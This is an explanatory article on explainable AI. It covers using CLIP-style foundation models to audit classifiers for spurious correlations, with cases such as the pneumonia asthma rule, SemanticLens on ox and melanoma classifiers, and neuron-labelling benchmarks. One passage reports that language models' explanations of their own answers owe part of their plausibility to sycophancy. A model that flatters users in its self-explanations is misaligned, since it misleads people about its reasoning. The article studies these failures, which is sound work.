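# Using foundation models to check other models' explanations against world knowledge and to find biases

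## What does it mean to check an explanation against world knowledge?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the part of machine learning that tries to find out why a model gives its outputs. An XAI method might show that a film-review classifier relied on the word "dull", or that an X-ray classifier responded to one corner of the scan. It doesn't show whether relying on that word or corner makes sense. Judging that takes world knowledge, meaning facts and regularities about the world that come from neither the model nor its training labels. Human experts have usually supplied this knowledge. A more recent idea is to get it from a foundation model, such as a language model, which is a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks.

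Checking an explanation this way involves two models. The explained model is the one being examined, often a classifier for a single task. The checker is the foundation model that people use to interpret, judge or question the explained model. *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) calls the position of foundation models ambiguous, because their complexity makes them hard to explain, yet researchers increasingly use them as tools for explaining. Of the 122 studies it surveys, 96 used foundation models to produce explanations and 26 tried to make foundation models themselves more explainable.

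Explanations take several forms. Feature importance gives each part of an input a score. LIME, one of the most common methods, hides parts of an image or text, records how the explained model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to altered inputs that stay close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025, *Which LIME should I trust?*). Concept explanations estimate how much properties that people can name, such as "striped", matter to the output. A neuron description attaches a phrase such as "palm tree" to a single unit inside a network. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a higher income that would have got an applicant the loan.

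### Why the data cannot settle the question

A model can do well on a test for the wrong reason. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller. Shape, position and pixel count all fit the training data, and nothing in the data marks shape as the right rule. The expectation that the network should use shape comes from people, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution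 is "in the eye of the beholder".

Position here is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the data but not for reasons relevant to the task. A model that relies on such a link has learned a shortcut. One classifier in the same paper detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) describes a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag common in horse photographs. Recognising these as bad reasons requires knowing that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs and that a copyright tag is not part of a horse.

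### Faithfulness and plausibility

A bad reason given in an explanation can be blamed on the model only if the model actually used that reason. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. In a check against world knowledge, an explanation is plausible if it agrees with what people consider sensible or with a reference source. An explanation can have either property without the other. The table shows the four combinations for the X-ray classifier.

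| | Plausible explanation | Implausible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model relies on lung tissue and the explanation highlights lung tissue. Nothing looks wrong. | The model relies on the metal token and the explanation highlights the token. This suggests a fault in the model. |
| **Unfaithful** | The model relies on the metal token and the explanation highlights lung tissue. This hides the fault. | The model relies on lung tissue and the explanation highlights the token. This is a false alarm, and the fault lies in the explanation method. |

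A faithful but implausible explanation helps someone looking for a model's faults. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls implausible explanations the really useful ones, but this is true only if they are also faithful, because explanation methods produce oddities of their own. For example, attention scores, which record how much weight a language model gives to each word as it processes a text, are often highest for function words and delimiters. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) notes that researchers have long disputed whether these scores are faithful explanations.

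An unfaithful but plausible explanation does more harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not match how the model reached that prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) rates language models' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible but questionably faithful, and traces part of their plausibility to sycophancy, the models' tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

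Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can judge only an explanation's plausibility by reading it, not its faithfulness, since anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. The same seems to apply to a foundation model that reads and approves an explanation, however much it knows about medicine or law. Checking faithfulness requires a test on the explained model itself, one that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes one such test, in which researchers replace a model's weights with random values. Some explanation methods give the same output as before, so that output cannot have explained anything about the model. Few methods will pass every test of this sort, because explanations lose information by simplifying. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to grade faithfulness by degree.

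### The asthma rule

The best-known case of a faithful but implausible explanation comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler technique. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project still chose logistic regression.

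Another method in the comparison learned readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk of dying below that of pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. Without hospital care their risk is much higher, so using the rule to send them home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

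The researchers could delete the rule from the rule-based system. They assumed the neural networks had learned the same thing, and they knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining without the asthma feature. They worried more about what else the networks had learned, because nobody could inspect them to find out. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended not admitting them.

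Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features per patient. About 11% of the patients had died. They used a type of model that people can read term by term:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y records whether the patient died, g converts the probability of death into log odds, and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the risk score, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. An extra point on the score more than doubles the odds of death. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above logistic regression at 0.843 and random forests at 0.846, so making it readable did not hurt its performance here. It learned the asthma pattern again, and also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk, which the project in the 1990s had missed.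 In a 2017 abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana explained part of the oversight by noting that the old rule-based system had happened to learn no rule about chest pain or heart disease, though the neural network probably had.

A language model with good medical knowledge could have flagged the asthma rule, since asthma is a chronic disease of the airways and doctors regard asthmatics with pneumonia as high-risk patients. It might also have suggested intensive care as the cause of the odd result.

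World knowledge could not have settled much else. The rule described the data correctly, so it would have been wrong to conclude that the model had misread its data. Confirming where these hospitals sent asthmatics after they arrived took evidence about admissions. Medical knowledge also doesn't determine how to repair the rule. Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which repairs a model of the same kind, removes the effect and calls this a conservative edit, because one could argue for the higher risk. Whether the rule is a fault depends on how the model is used. The rule helps forecast deaths among patients who will get the usual care, but it could kill people if the model is used to decide who gets that care.

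Other terms in the 2015 model would test a checker differently. Patients with a respiration rate of zero get a low risk score, which makes no medical sense but is harmless in practice because zero means a missing value in this dataset. Predicted risk also jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may change people's activity and insurance, and that practitioners may treat patients over 85 differently, but they allow that the jump at 86 could be an artefact of the model. The explanation would sound reasonable even if it were. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues more generally that XAI by default explains the model, not the world, and that people too easily turn a pattern inside a model into a plausible account of the world. A checker trained on a lot of medical text can easily produce such accounts.

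### Questioning a model or justifying it

The harm a convenient story does depends on what people want the explanation for. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) divides the field into two cultures. BLUE XAI addresses users, such as bank customers or patients, and aims at trust, legal rights and responsible use. RED XAI addresses developers and auditors, who want to explore a model, debug it and learn from it. Biecek and Samek think RED XAI has received too little attention. The same checker could serve either culture. If someone asks it why a metal token might be a reasonable sign of pneumonia, it may well supply a justification. Asking what could be wrong with relying on the token gives a better chance of finding the shortcut.

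Biecek and Samek also criticise a common way of scoring explanation methods. In medical imaging, researchers often ask an expert to outline the tumour and then measure how far the explanation overlaps with this outline, or mask. A poor overlap counts against the explanation method. But the model may have relied on the wrong part of the image, in which case the method has correctly exposed a fault in the model. In the table's terms, the overlap score does not distinguish a faithful but implausible explanation from an unfaithful one. They add that for some problems nobody can draw a correct mask, and that some decisions have several equally valid explanations. These problems remain when a foundation model supplies the reference instead of a human, so a mismatch is just as ambiguous.

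### Earlier sources of reference knowledge

Masks are one of several ways researchers have used outside knowledge, and each has either taken a lot of work or been incomplete. The simplest is to show the model to experts. That worked for the pneumonia model, which had 56 terms. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000. They discussed only three patients and the six most important terms for each. Expert knowledge can also be coarser than the data. Medical experts in the original project had divided continuous measurements such as age into clinically meaningful ranges, and a model that used these ranges had an AUC about 0.01 lower than one that learned the curves from the data.

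For text, the usual reference is a set of words that human annotators have highlighted as justifying a label. A score then measures how well the words important to the model match these highlights. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes ERASER, a benchmark that does this across several datasets, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes HateExplain, which does it for hate speech. Annotators have to highlight words again for each new task. Their highlights may also leave out valid reasons, since two competent people may give different and equally good ones, and *From Plausible to Actionable* faults the usual scores for ignoring this variation. Image labels have similar limits. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the announcement of a model discussed below, calls typical vision datasets labour-intensive and costly, and says they teach only a narrow set of visual concepts.

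A more ambitious approach uses an ontology, a formal description of a subject that lists its concepts and the relations between them, for example that every professor is a researcher with a tenured position. A program can reason over such statements, and people can read and correct them. The hard part is connecting the ontology to a trained model. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) describes one method that trains a separate small network for each concept, to detect that concept in the explained model's internal activity. Building an ontology for each dataset can be impractical when time is short. Linking the data to a general one, such as DBpedia, which draws on Wikipedia, still takes human supervision and manual tuning. The problem with the asthma rule was causality, and Confalonieri and Guizzardi found only a few attempts to model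 causality in an ontology.

A foundation model has broad knowledge and doesn't need new annotations for each task, but its knowledge is harder to inspect than an ontology, which people can read. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) found no general method for extracting rules from foundation models for tables or time series and validating those rules. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a checker's answers can be trusted.

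### How CLIP compares an image with a text

Much of the work on image classifiers uses CLIP, a vision-language model (one that handles images and text together) from OpenAI. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a text encoder turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Training pushes the embeddings of a picture and its own text towards the same direction, and those of mismatched pairs apart. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity:

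sim(I, T) = (e_I · e_T) / (‖e_I‖ ‖e_T‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two embeddings, so that only their directions affect the score. The score is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers and a photograph's embedding were (3, 4), a caption at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and one at (4, −3) would score 0. To classify a picture, CLIP computes this score for every candidate caption, multiplies the scores by a constant and converts them into probabilities.

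Researchers can use this score to search images by description. *Clarify* (2024) uses it to find images that match a spurious attribute described in words, so a phrase can replace thousands of labels. With the horse classifier, one could rank the photographs by their similarity to "a copyright tag" and see whether accuracy drops at the bottom of the list. The score measures only how well a picture matches a phrase, so a high score for "a copyright tag" doesn't show that a tag is a poor reason to answer "horse".

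### Translating, judging and proposing

Foundation models do three jobs in this field. The first is to name what is inside the model being explained. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), for example, uses a foundation model as a "semantic expert" on a network's neurons. CLIP is well suited to this job. The second is to judge whether an explanation that is already in words is sensible. The third is to propose biases that nobody has yet observed, so that someone can test for them.

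The features in the pneumonia study already had names, so they needed no translation. Spotting the asthma rule was a judgement. The worry about pregnant women was a proposal, because the researchers had no evidence of such a pattern and suspected it from what they knew about hospitals. Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A wrong name for a neuron misleads everyone who later relies on it, and a wrong judgement can lead people to accept a dangerous rule. A wrong proposal wastes one test, as long as somebody runs the test.

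The suggestion that foundation models should supply the judgement is recent. Knab and colleagues proposed it explicitly in 2025, as a direction for future work. They suggest assessing whether a foundation model's knowledge aligns with the explained model's decisions, and systematically cross-checking the two to find biases. The idea is not among the challenges that Biecek and Samek set for RED XAI in 2024. Their closest challenge concerns equally accurate models that behave differently. A developer might choose among these by "compatibility with domain knowledge", but Biecek and Samek leave open where that knowledge would come from. They discuss foundation models only as models that need explaining.

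## How can a vision-language model audit the inside of an image classifier?

The asthma rule was easy to find because the rule-based system printed its rules in words. An image classifier has no such readable rules. ResNet50v2, a widely used one, has 2,048 neurons in its last feature layer, and each neuron is a number that changes from picture to picture. SemanticLens matches such neurons to phrases, then compares those phrases with what the task should require. Maximilian Dreyer, Jim Berend and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) present the method in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Their January 2025 preprint describes the experiments in detail, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper that August.

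### From a neuron to a phrase

The method starts by running the model being explained on a large set of images and keeping the ones that activate each neuron most. Dreyer and colleagues keep 30 per neuron for models trained on ImageNet, a dataset of everyday objects and animals in 1,000 classes. A neuron may respond to only a small part of an image, so they crop each image to the region that matters for that neuron.

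The checker then turns each crop into an embedding. For ImageNet the checker is Mobile-CLIP, a compact relative of CLIP. The average of these embeddings stands for the neuron:

ϑₖ = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the crops for neuron k, and F is the checker's image encoder. Averaging weakens whatever the crops don't share. If the crops show palm trees in front of beaches, hotels and roads, the average mostly loses the backgrounds and keeps the palm trees. If every crop also shows a beach, the average keeps the beach too.

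CLIP places phrases in the same space as images, so anyone can search an image classifier for neurons that match a phrase, using cosine similarity to compare them. When Dreyer and colleagues searched ResNet50v2 for "person", the two closest neurons responded to hijabs and to dark skin. A search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to text laid over a picture. Earlier researchers had found such neurons largely by chance. A search can also show what is missing. For example, no neuron in the model matched Angus or Hereford, two breeds of cattle.

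A neuron that detects palm trees does no harm to the class "Ox" if the model ignores it when recognising oxen. The last step therefore measures how much each neuron contributes to a prediction, with a technique called Concept Relevance Propagation. It starts from the model's score for a class and passes that score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that produced it. The share that arrives at a neuron is its relevance. (The same technique finds the region to crop.)

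*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), the best-known earlier method, also used CLIP to label neurons, but it does not examine how the model uses a concept when it makes a prediction. Before CLIP-Dissect, labelling needed a set of images in which people had marked every concept by hand. CLIP-Dissect instead uses CLIP to estimate how strongly each concept appears in each image, and gives a neuron the concept whose estimates best match its activations. Dreyer and colleagues see another weakness in methods that compare activation patterns over whole images. A neuron for eyes and a neuron for noses fire on the same photographs of faces, so their patterns look alike, whereas crops can show the difference.

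### Scoring a neuron against two lists

For an audit, someone writes down the concepts that the model should use for a class and the ones that it shouldn't. Each neuron then gets a score against each list:

aₖ(valid) = max over v in the valid list of [s(v, ϑₖ) − s(∅, ϑₖ)]

aₖ(spurious) = max over v in the spurious list of [s(v, ϑₖ) − s(∅, ϑₖ)]

The function s is cosine similarity, and ∅ is an empty prompt, such as "an image of" with no object named. The score is the neuron's highest similarity to anything on the list, minus its similarity to the empty prompt.

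Suppose a neuron's best match on the spurious list is "palm tree", with a similarity of 0.27, and its best match on the valid list is "curved horns", with a similarity of 0.19. Its similarity to the empty prompt is 0.21. Subtracting that gives a spurious score of 0.27 − 0.21 = 0.06 and a valid score of 0.19 − 0.21 = −0.02, so the neuron is more similar to "palm tree" than to the empty prompt, but less similar to "curved horns" than to the empty prompt. The margin of 0.06 is above the cut-offs that Dreyer and colleagues use to label neurons, which are 0.01 in one experiment and 0.025 in another.

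The empty prompt lowers both scores by the same amount, so it never changes which list fits a neuron better. It sets the zero point, which allows a neuron to match neither list. SemanticLens can therefore separate out the relevant neurons that match no phrase for a person to inspect. TCAV, an older auditing method, measures only how sensitive a model is to a concept that the auditor names, and leaves the rest of the model unexamined.

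A neuron's score is the maximum over a list of phrases, so adding a phrase can raise the score but never lower it. An audit with a long list of spurious concepts will therefore flag more neurons as spurious than one with a short list, even in the same model.

### What the classifier uses to recognise an ox

Dreyer and colleagues examined the class "Ox" in most detail. They first compared the neurons with a list of words for body parts, breeds, farm work and landscapes. Some neurons relevant to the class matched nothing on the list. The researchers looked at the images that activated these neurons and recognised an Indian person, a palm tree and a watermark. All three appear alongside oxen in ImageNet, whose photographs include, for example, farmers ploughing fields with oxen. The same neurons were relevant to other classes. For example, the neuron for an Indian person was relevant to "butcher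 shop", "scale" and "rickshaw".

The audit then used 16 valid concepts, such as curved horns, hooves and a wide muzzle, and 19 spurious ones, which now included the three discoveries. Based on the scores, some of the neurons that mattered for "Ox" matched short, rough fur and curved horns, and others matched palm trees, carts and Indian people. CLIP made it quick to match neurons to concepts, but the palm tree was on the list because a person had already seen it in the pictures.

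To test whether these neurons affect the model's answers, Dreyer and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make pictures with the spurious features and no ox. They compared the model's "Ox" scores on these pictures with its scores on real photographs of oxen, again using AUC, which here is the chance that a random ox photograph gets a higher score than a random generated picture. The AUC was above 0.98 for pictures with a single spurious feature, so a picture with only a palm tree, for example, rarely scored higher than an ox photograph. It fell to 0.91 for pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, and "Ox" was among the model's five most likely classes for more than half of them.

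An AUC of 0.91 still means that the real ox image scored higher in about nine comparisons out of ten. The features together have some effect, but horns and fur have a larger one. The test also relies on the image generator to leave out the ox when the prompt asks for a cart, and it may not, because image generators learn from photographs in which the two appear together.

A comparison with a second classifier is stronger evidence that the neuron labels are meaningful, because the labels correctly predicted a difference in behaviour. The audit found a palm-tree neuron in the ResNet but none in VGG-16, an older network. When the researchers put the person and cart under palm trees instead of in savanna, the ResNet's "Ox" score changed much more than VGG-16's. Dreyer and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether alignment scores correlate with actual misbehaviour in general.

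### Who decides what is valid?

After the ox class, Dreyer and colleagues examined 26 more ImageNet classes, this time scoring the most relevant neurons only against lists of valid concepts. Every class had at least one relevant neuron that didn't match its list. For example, snow was relevant to "shovel", a child to "screwdriver" and a Black person to "steel drum". They conclude that the model relies on spurious or background features in every case.

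The conclusion depends a lot on the lists of valid concepts, which have around 15 phrases each. The list for "red fox" includes running through snow and hiding in grass, the one for "honeycomb" includes bees crawling over it, and the one for "pier" includes a view of open water. The list for "shovel" describes only metal and wood, so snow counts against the model. Each choice is defensible, but they don't follow a common rule about backgrounds. A stricter list would make the model look worse on foxes, and adding "clearing snow" to the shovel list would make it look better on shovels.

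Listing carts as spurious for the ox raises a similar problem. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers sort the neurons for "Ox" into breeds, physical attributes and work, with ploughing under work. Oxen are working animals, so a cart is some evidence that the animal in front of it is an ox and not a bison. Relying on the cart may help a model that sorts holiday photographs, but it would be a fault in a model that counts cattle in a field. As with the asthma rule, whether the reliance is a fault depends on how the model is used, and CLIP has no information about that.

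The institute's publicity plays down the human contribution. The press release, Fraunhofer HHI (2025), says the method works without human intervention, and compares a neural network to an Airbus with over four million parts whose function engineers must understand and document. The project page, Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens*, makes the more modest claim of "minimal human input". Collecting crops, embedding them and comparing them with phrases is automatic. But engineers check an aircraft part against a specification, and the specification for an ox neuron is the pair of lists. CLIP contributes only the knowledge of what palm trees look like, while people supplied the knowledge that a palm tree is not part of an ox.

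### The melanoma audit

Dermatologists already have a specification for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Their ABCDE rule lists its visible warning signs: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a large diameter and evolution over time. Dreyer and colleagues used the rule to audit a VGG-16 model that classifies close-up photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or not. The photographs came from ISIC 2019, a public dataset of 25,331 images. The team checked the model with WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP model trained on skin lesions, instead of ordinary CLIP.

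They turned the rule into phrases such as "asymmetric lesion", "ragged border", "blue-white veil" and "crusty surface". The list of spurious features came largely from artefacts reported in earlier studies, including hairs, plasters, rulers, ink marks and reddened skin. The audit found neurons for several of the dermatologists' signs, among them the blue-white veil and irregular streaks. It also found one neuron for a measurement scale bar, one for blue plasters and one for red skin. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and the scale bar counted slightly more towards melanoma.

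Two of the five ABCDE criteria for melanoma, diameter and change over time, are hard to judge from a single photograph. When two dermatologists graded 100 melanoma images for *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, they scored only asymmetry, border and colour. They left out diameter because most of the images had no scale, and change over time because one image can't show it. SemanticLens uses signs such as crusting and bleeding in place of change over time. Diameter is harder to handle, because a model could judge it properly only with something like a ruler in the picture, and rulers are on the list of spurious features. Listing them there makes sense if the mere presence of a ruler pushes the model towards melanoma, but not if the model has learned to use the ruler to measure the lesion. Similarity to the phrase "ruler" can't distinguish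 these two cases.

The researchers then tried two repairs. In the first, they pruned the network by switching off the neurons that matched artefacts, 40 of the 512 in the layer before the output. In the second, they retrained it on altered data. They removed training images that contained artefacts, which they found by looking at the images that most activated the suspicious neurons, and pasted handmade artefacts onto randomly chosen training images so that plasters no longer correlated with the diagnosis.

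Both repairs slightly raised accuracy on clean test images, mostly for melanoma, where it went from 71.4% to 72.8%. The model still missed more than a quarter of the melanomas. To see whether it still relied on the artefacts, the researchers added them to clean images. They copied rulers and plasters from real photographs and imitated red skin by mixing 30% of a uniform reddish colour into the whole picture. The pruned model remained highly sensitive to the artefacts, and the red tint still lowered its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced this sensitivity.

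The likely reason is that pruning removed only the 40 neurons that best matched the artefacts, and others also carried information about them. The earlier layers still detected plasters and redness, and some of the remaining 472 neurons could pass this information on while responding mainly to something else. Retraining removed the benefit of using the artefacts, so it didn't matter which neurons carried the information.

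*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines attention heads in models trained on chest X-rays. Attention heads determine which regions of an image a vision transformer draws information from, and some heads in these models concentrated on annotations printed on the X-ray. Disabling one of these heads made no significant difference to the model's output (p = 0.340), and neither did disabling all three that the researchers had identified (p = 0.532). The researchers conclude that the signal is spread too widely for targeted removal. But the result would be the same if the heads detected the annotations without affecting the diagnosis. The researchers identify fine-tuning on X-rays without annotations as the direct test, which they leave for future work.

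The red tint raises doubt about the melanoma test. The audit had found that red skin counts towards "not melanoma", so tinting pictures red should have raised accuracy on lesions other than melanoma, but accuracy fell. The tint also changes the colour of the lesion, and varied colour is a sign of melanoma, so the test may have triggered more than the red-skin neurons. Plasters and rulers are cleaner tests because they cover only part of the picture.

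The audit still helped with the repair that worked, because it led the researchers to the faulty training images. *X-SYS* (2026) describes a later, interactive version of SemanticLens in which users can search for a concept and then turn the matching neurons up or down to see how a prediction changes. In one example, a medical model misclassifies a melanoma after someone adds the word "regular" to the picture.

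### Neurons that respond to several things

An average embedding is meaningful only if the images behind it have something in common. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things (they are polysemantic), and the average resembles none of them. Others respond to a single property that no one thought to list. One neuron in an earlier version of the ResNet helps to recognise both burritos and a breed of spotted hunting dog. It seems to detect a spotted texture, which makes sense when you see the pictures side by side, but a list of dog parts or foods would not include it.

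VGG-16 has many such neurons, and its neurons match both lists poorly. Its decisions are also spread across more neurons, with none contributing more than 8.0% of the relevance for "Ox", against a maximum of 60.8% in the ResNet. Its low spurious score doesn't make it a cleaner model. On pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart in savanna, its AUC was below 0.9, about as bad as the ResNet's. A low score can mean that a model uses no spurious concepts, or that its neurons are hard to read.

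To tell these cases apart, Dreyer and colleagues measure how readable a neuron is. Its clarity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of its example images. To measure polysemanticity, they split the examples into two clusters and subtract the similarity between the clusters from 1. They tested these measures, and a third for the similarity between two neurons, in studies with more than 218 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The measures' correlations with people's ratings were above 0.74. In one task, participants saw three groups of images, two from the same neuron and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. They were right 85.6% of the time, while comparing embeddings gave the right answer more than 97% of the time.

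These results are good evidence that embeddings capture what people see as similar. However, the researchers filtered the answers first, keeping only 59 of 108 sets in the similarity study. They dropped participants who did badly and those whose confidence did not fall as the images became more alike. The second filter favours people who answer as the theory expects, so it may have raised the correlation. The participants never judged whether a neuron's label was correct or whether a concept was valid, so the figure of 0.74 does not measure the accuracy of an audit.

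Developers can make a model easier to interpret while they train it. Dreyer and colleagues added a penalty for activity in the last feature layer, which pushes a network to use fewer neurons at a time. In one ResNet, the clarity score rose from 45.0% to 60.2% and polysemanticity fell from 91.5% to 67.0%. In another, polysemanticity fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%. The melanoma model was trained with such a penalty, so an audit of a medical classifier trained without one might find less.

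### How often are the labels right?

A label is a claim about what activates a neuron, and researchers can test it by generating new images. Dreyer and colleagues generated 40 pictures for every label with Stable Diffusion and measured how strongly each neuron responded to the pictures for its own label. A score of 1 means that no other label's pictures activated the neuron more, and 0 means that none activated it less. They tested 200 neurons in each of five classifiers, with labels from three vocabularies: Paco, which has many object parts; Broden, which mixes objects with colours and textures; and the ImageNet class names. Besides CLIP-Dissect, they tested INVERT, a labelling method that needs human annotations. The table gives the results for two of the classifiers.

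| Labelling method | ResNet50v2, Paco | ResNet50v2, Broden | ResNet50v2, ImageNet | VGG-13, Paco | VGG-13, Broden | VGG-13, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.129 | 0.086 | 0.055 | 0.251 | 0.209 | 0.200 |
| INVERT | 0.279 | 0.343 | 0.797 | 0.437 | 0.474 | 0.682 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.448 | 0.490 | 0.713 | 0.487 | 0.541 | 0.679 |
| SemanticLens | 0.488 | 0.448 | 0.754 | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.583 |

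All three methods do far better than chance, but none is reliable. SemanticLens is best at object parts, probably because of the cropping, and worst on VGG-13 with the other two vocabularies. Averaged over all classifiers and vocabularies, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.588 at its best setting and SemanticLens 0.542. Without a prompt template such as "a photograph of a" around each label, SemanticLens's score fell to 0.497. So SemanticLens doesn't label neurons better than its forerunner did, but it adds the link to the model's decisions.

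Some of the errors come from labelling a neuron with something that often appears alongside what it responds to. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same institute, describes a neuron that responds to cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so many of the pictures that activate the neuron most contain a cat, and a method that uses only those pictures may label it "cat". Another neuron responds to spider webs, and several methods label it "spider".

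Errors like these can badly mislead an audit. A classifier that recognises spiders by their webs is using a shortcut that will fail on a spider without a web. An auditor who sees the label "spider" on the most relevant neuron will count that neuron as valid. The label seems right because spiders and webs occur together, which is also why the classifier could learn the shortcut.

The remedy is to look at near misses as well. For each picture that strongly activates a neuron, Bouanani and colleagues find the most similar picture, according to CLIP, that activates it less than average. For a picture of a cat in a carton, that might be a cat without one. They then subtract what the two have in common:

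v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻)

Here φ(x⁺) is the embedding of the activating picture and φ(x⁻) that of the near miss, both scaled to length 1. The angle brackets give their cosine similarity, and γ sets how much to subtract. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, one for "carton" and one for "cat", a cat in a carton could be (0.6, 0.8) and the cat alone (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, so with γ = 1 the result is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), and only the carton remains. With γ = 0.5 the result is (0.6, 0.4), which keeps half of the cat component.

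This worked on the spider web. To test it more widely, Bouanani and colleagues generated pictures for each label and measured the neuron's average response to them as a percentage of its strongest response to any real picture. On a ResNet-50 with a fixed vocabulary, SemanticLens labels reached 28.2%, CLIP-Dissect labels 31.1% and the new method's labels 34.4%. CLIP-Dissect scored higher than SemanticLens on all four models tested. The method can subtract too much. For a neuron that responds to elephants, the near misses were other animals from the same habitat, so subtracting them removed most of the information that an elephant is an animal, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. When the subtraction was halved, the method chose the elephant label instead.

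Which method is best also depends on the measure used. Linear Explanations, a rival method that takes account of a neuron's whole range of activation, did worse than the new method on generated pictures but better when Bouanani and colleagues measured how well a label predicts a neuron's activity across ordinary images. It also came first, by a sizeable margin, when *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) had crowdworkers assess five leading methods. Such human tests used to be too expensive to run often. The paper estimates that its own would have cost $108,000 with a conventional design, and reduces that to $720.

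Automatic scores are cheaper still, but some of them miss obvious errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests whether a score drops when correct concept labels are removed from the images or extra ones are added, which roughly mimics a description that is too narrow or too broad. In the last layer of a scene-recognition network, AUC dropped in 99% of cases when labels were missing but in only 59% when there were extra ones. Recall, the share of the images activating a neuron that fit its label, never dropped when labels were added. Plain correlation passed both tests more than 99% of the time. A method that does best on a score that misses extra labels may simply give vague labels.

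### Specialist subjects

Labels are hardest to check in the fields where audits matter most, such as medicine. Bouanani and colleagues repeated their experiment on skin lesions, using 64 units derived from the inner activity of WhyLesionCLIP. The vision-language models that had suggested labels for everyday pictures gave generic, non-medical labels for skin lesions, so the researchers switched to GPT-5.2. They had no image generator for skin lesions, so instead of making test pictures, they measured how well each unit's activity correlated with the ratings of DermLIP, another vision-language model for dermatology.

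The best labels reached a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for those from SemanticLens. In one case, the older methods labelled a unit "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photograph was taken, while the new method labelled it "longitudinal nail streaks", a possible medical sign. But the near misses were almost identical to the activating pictures, with an average similarity of 0.96, so subtracting them in full also removed useful information.

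WhyLesionCLIP was both the model being explained and the checker in this experiment. If it confuses two kinds of lesion, the confusion affects both the units and the embeddings that describe them. DermLIP provides a second check, but it is the same kind of model. Bouanani and colleagues say that specialist fields need human experts to assess whether the labels are useful in practice.

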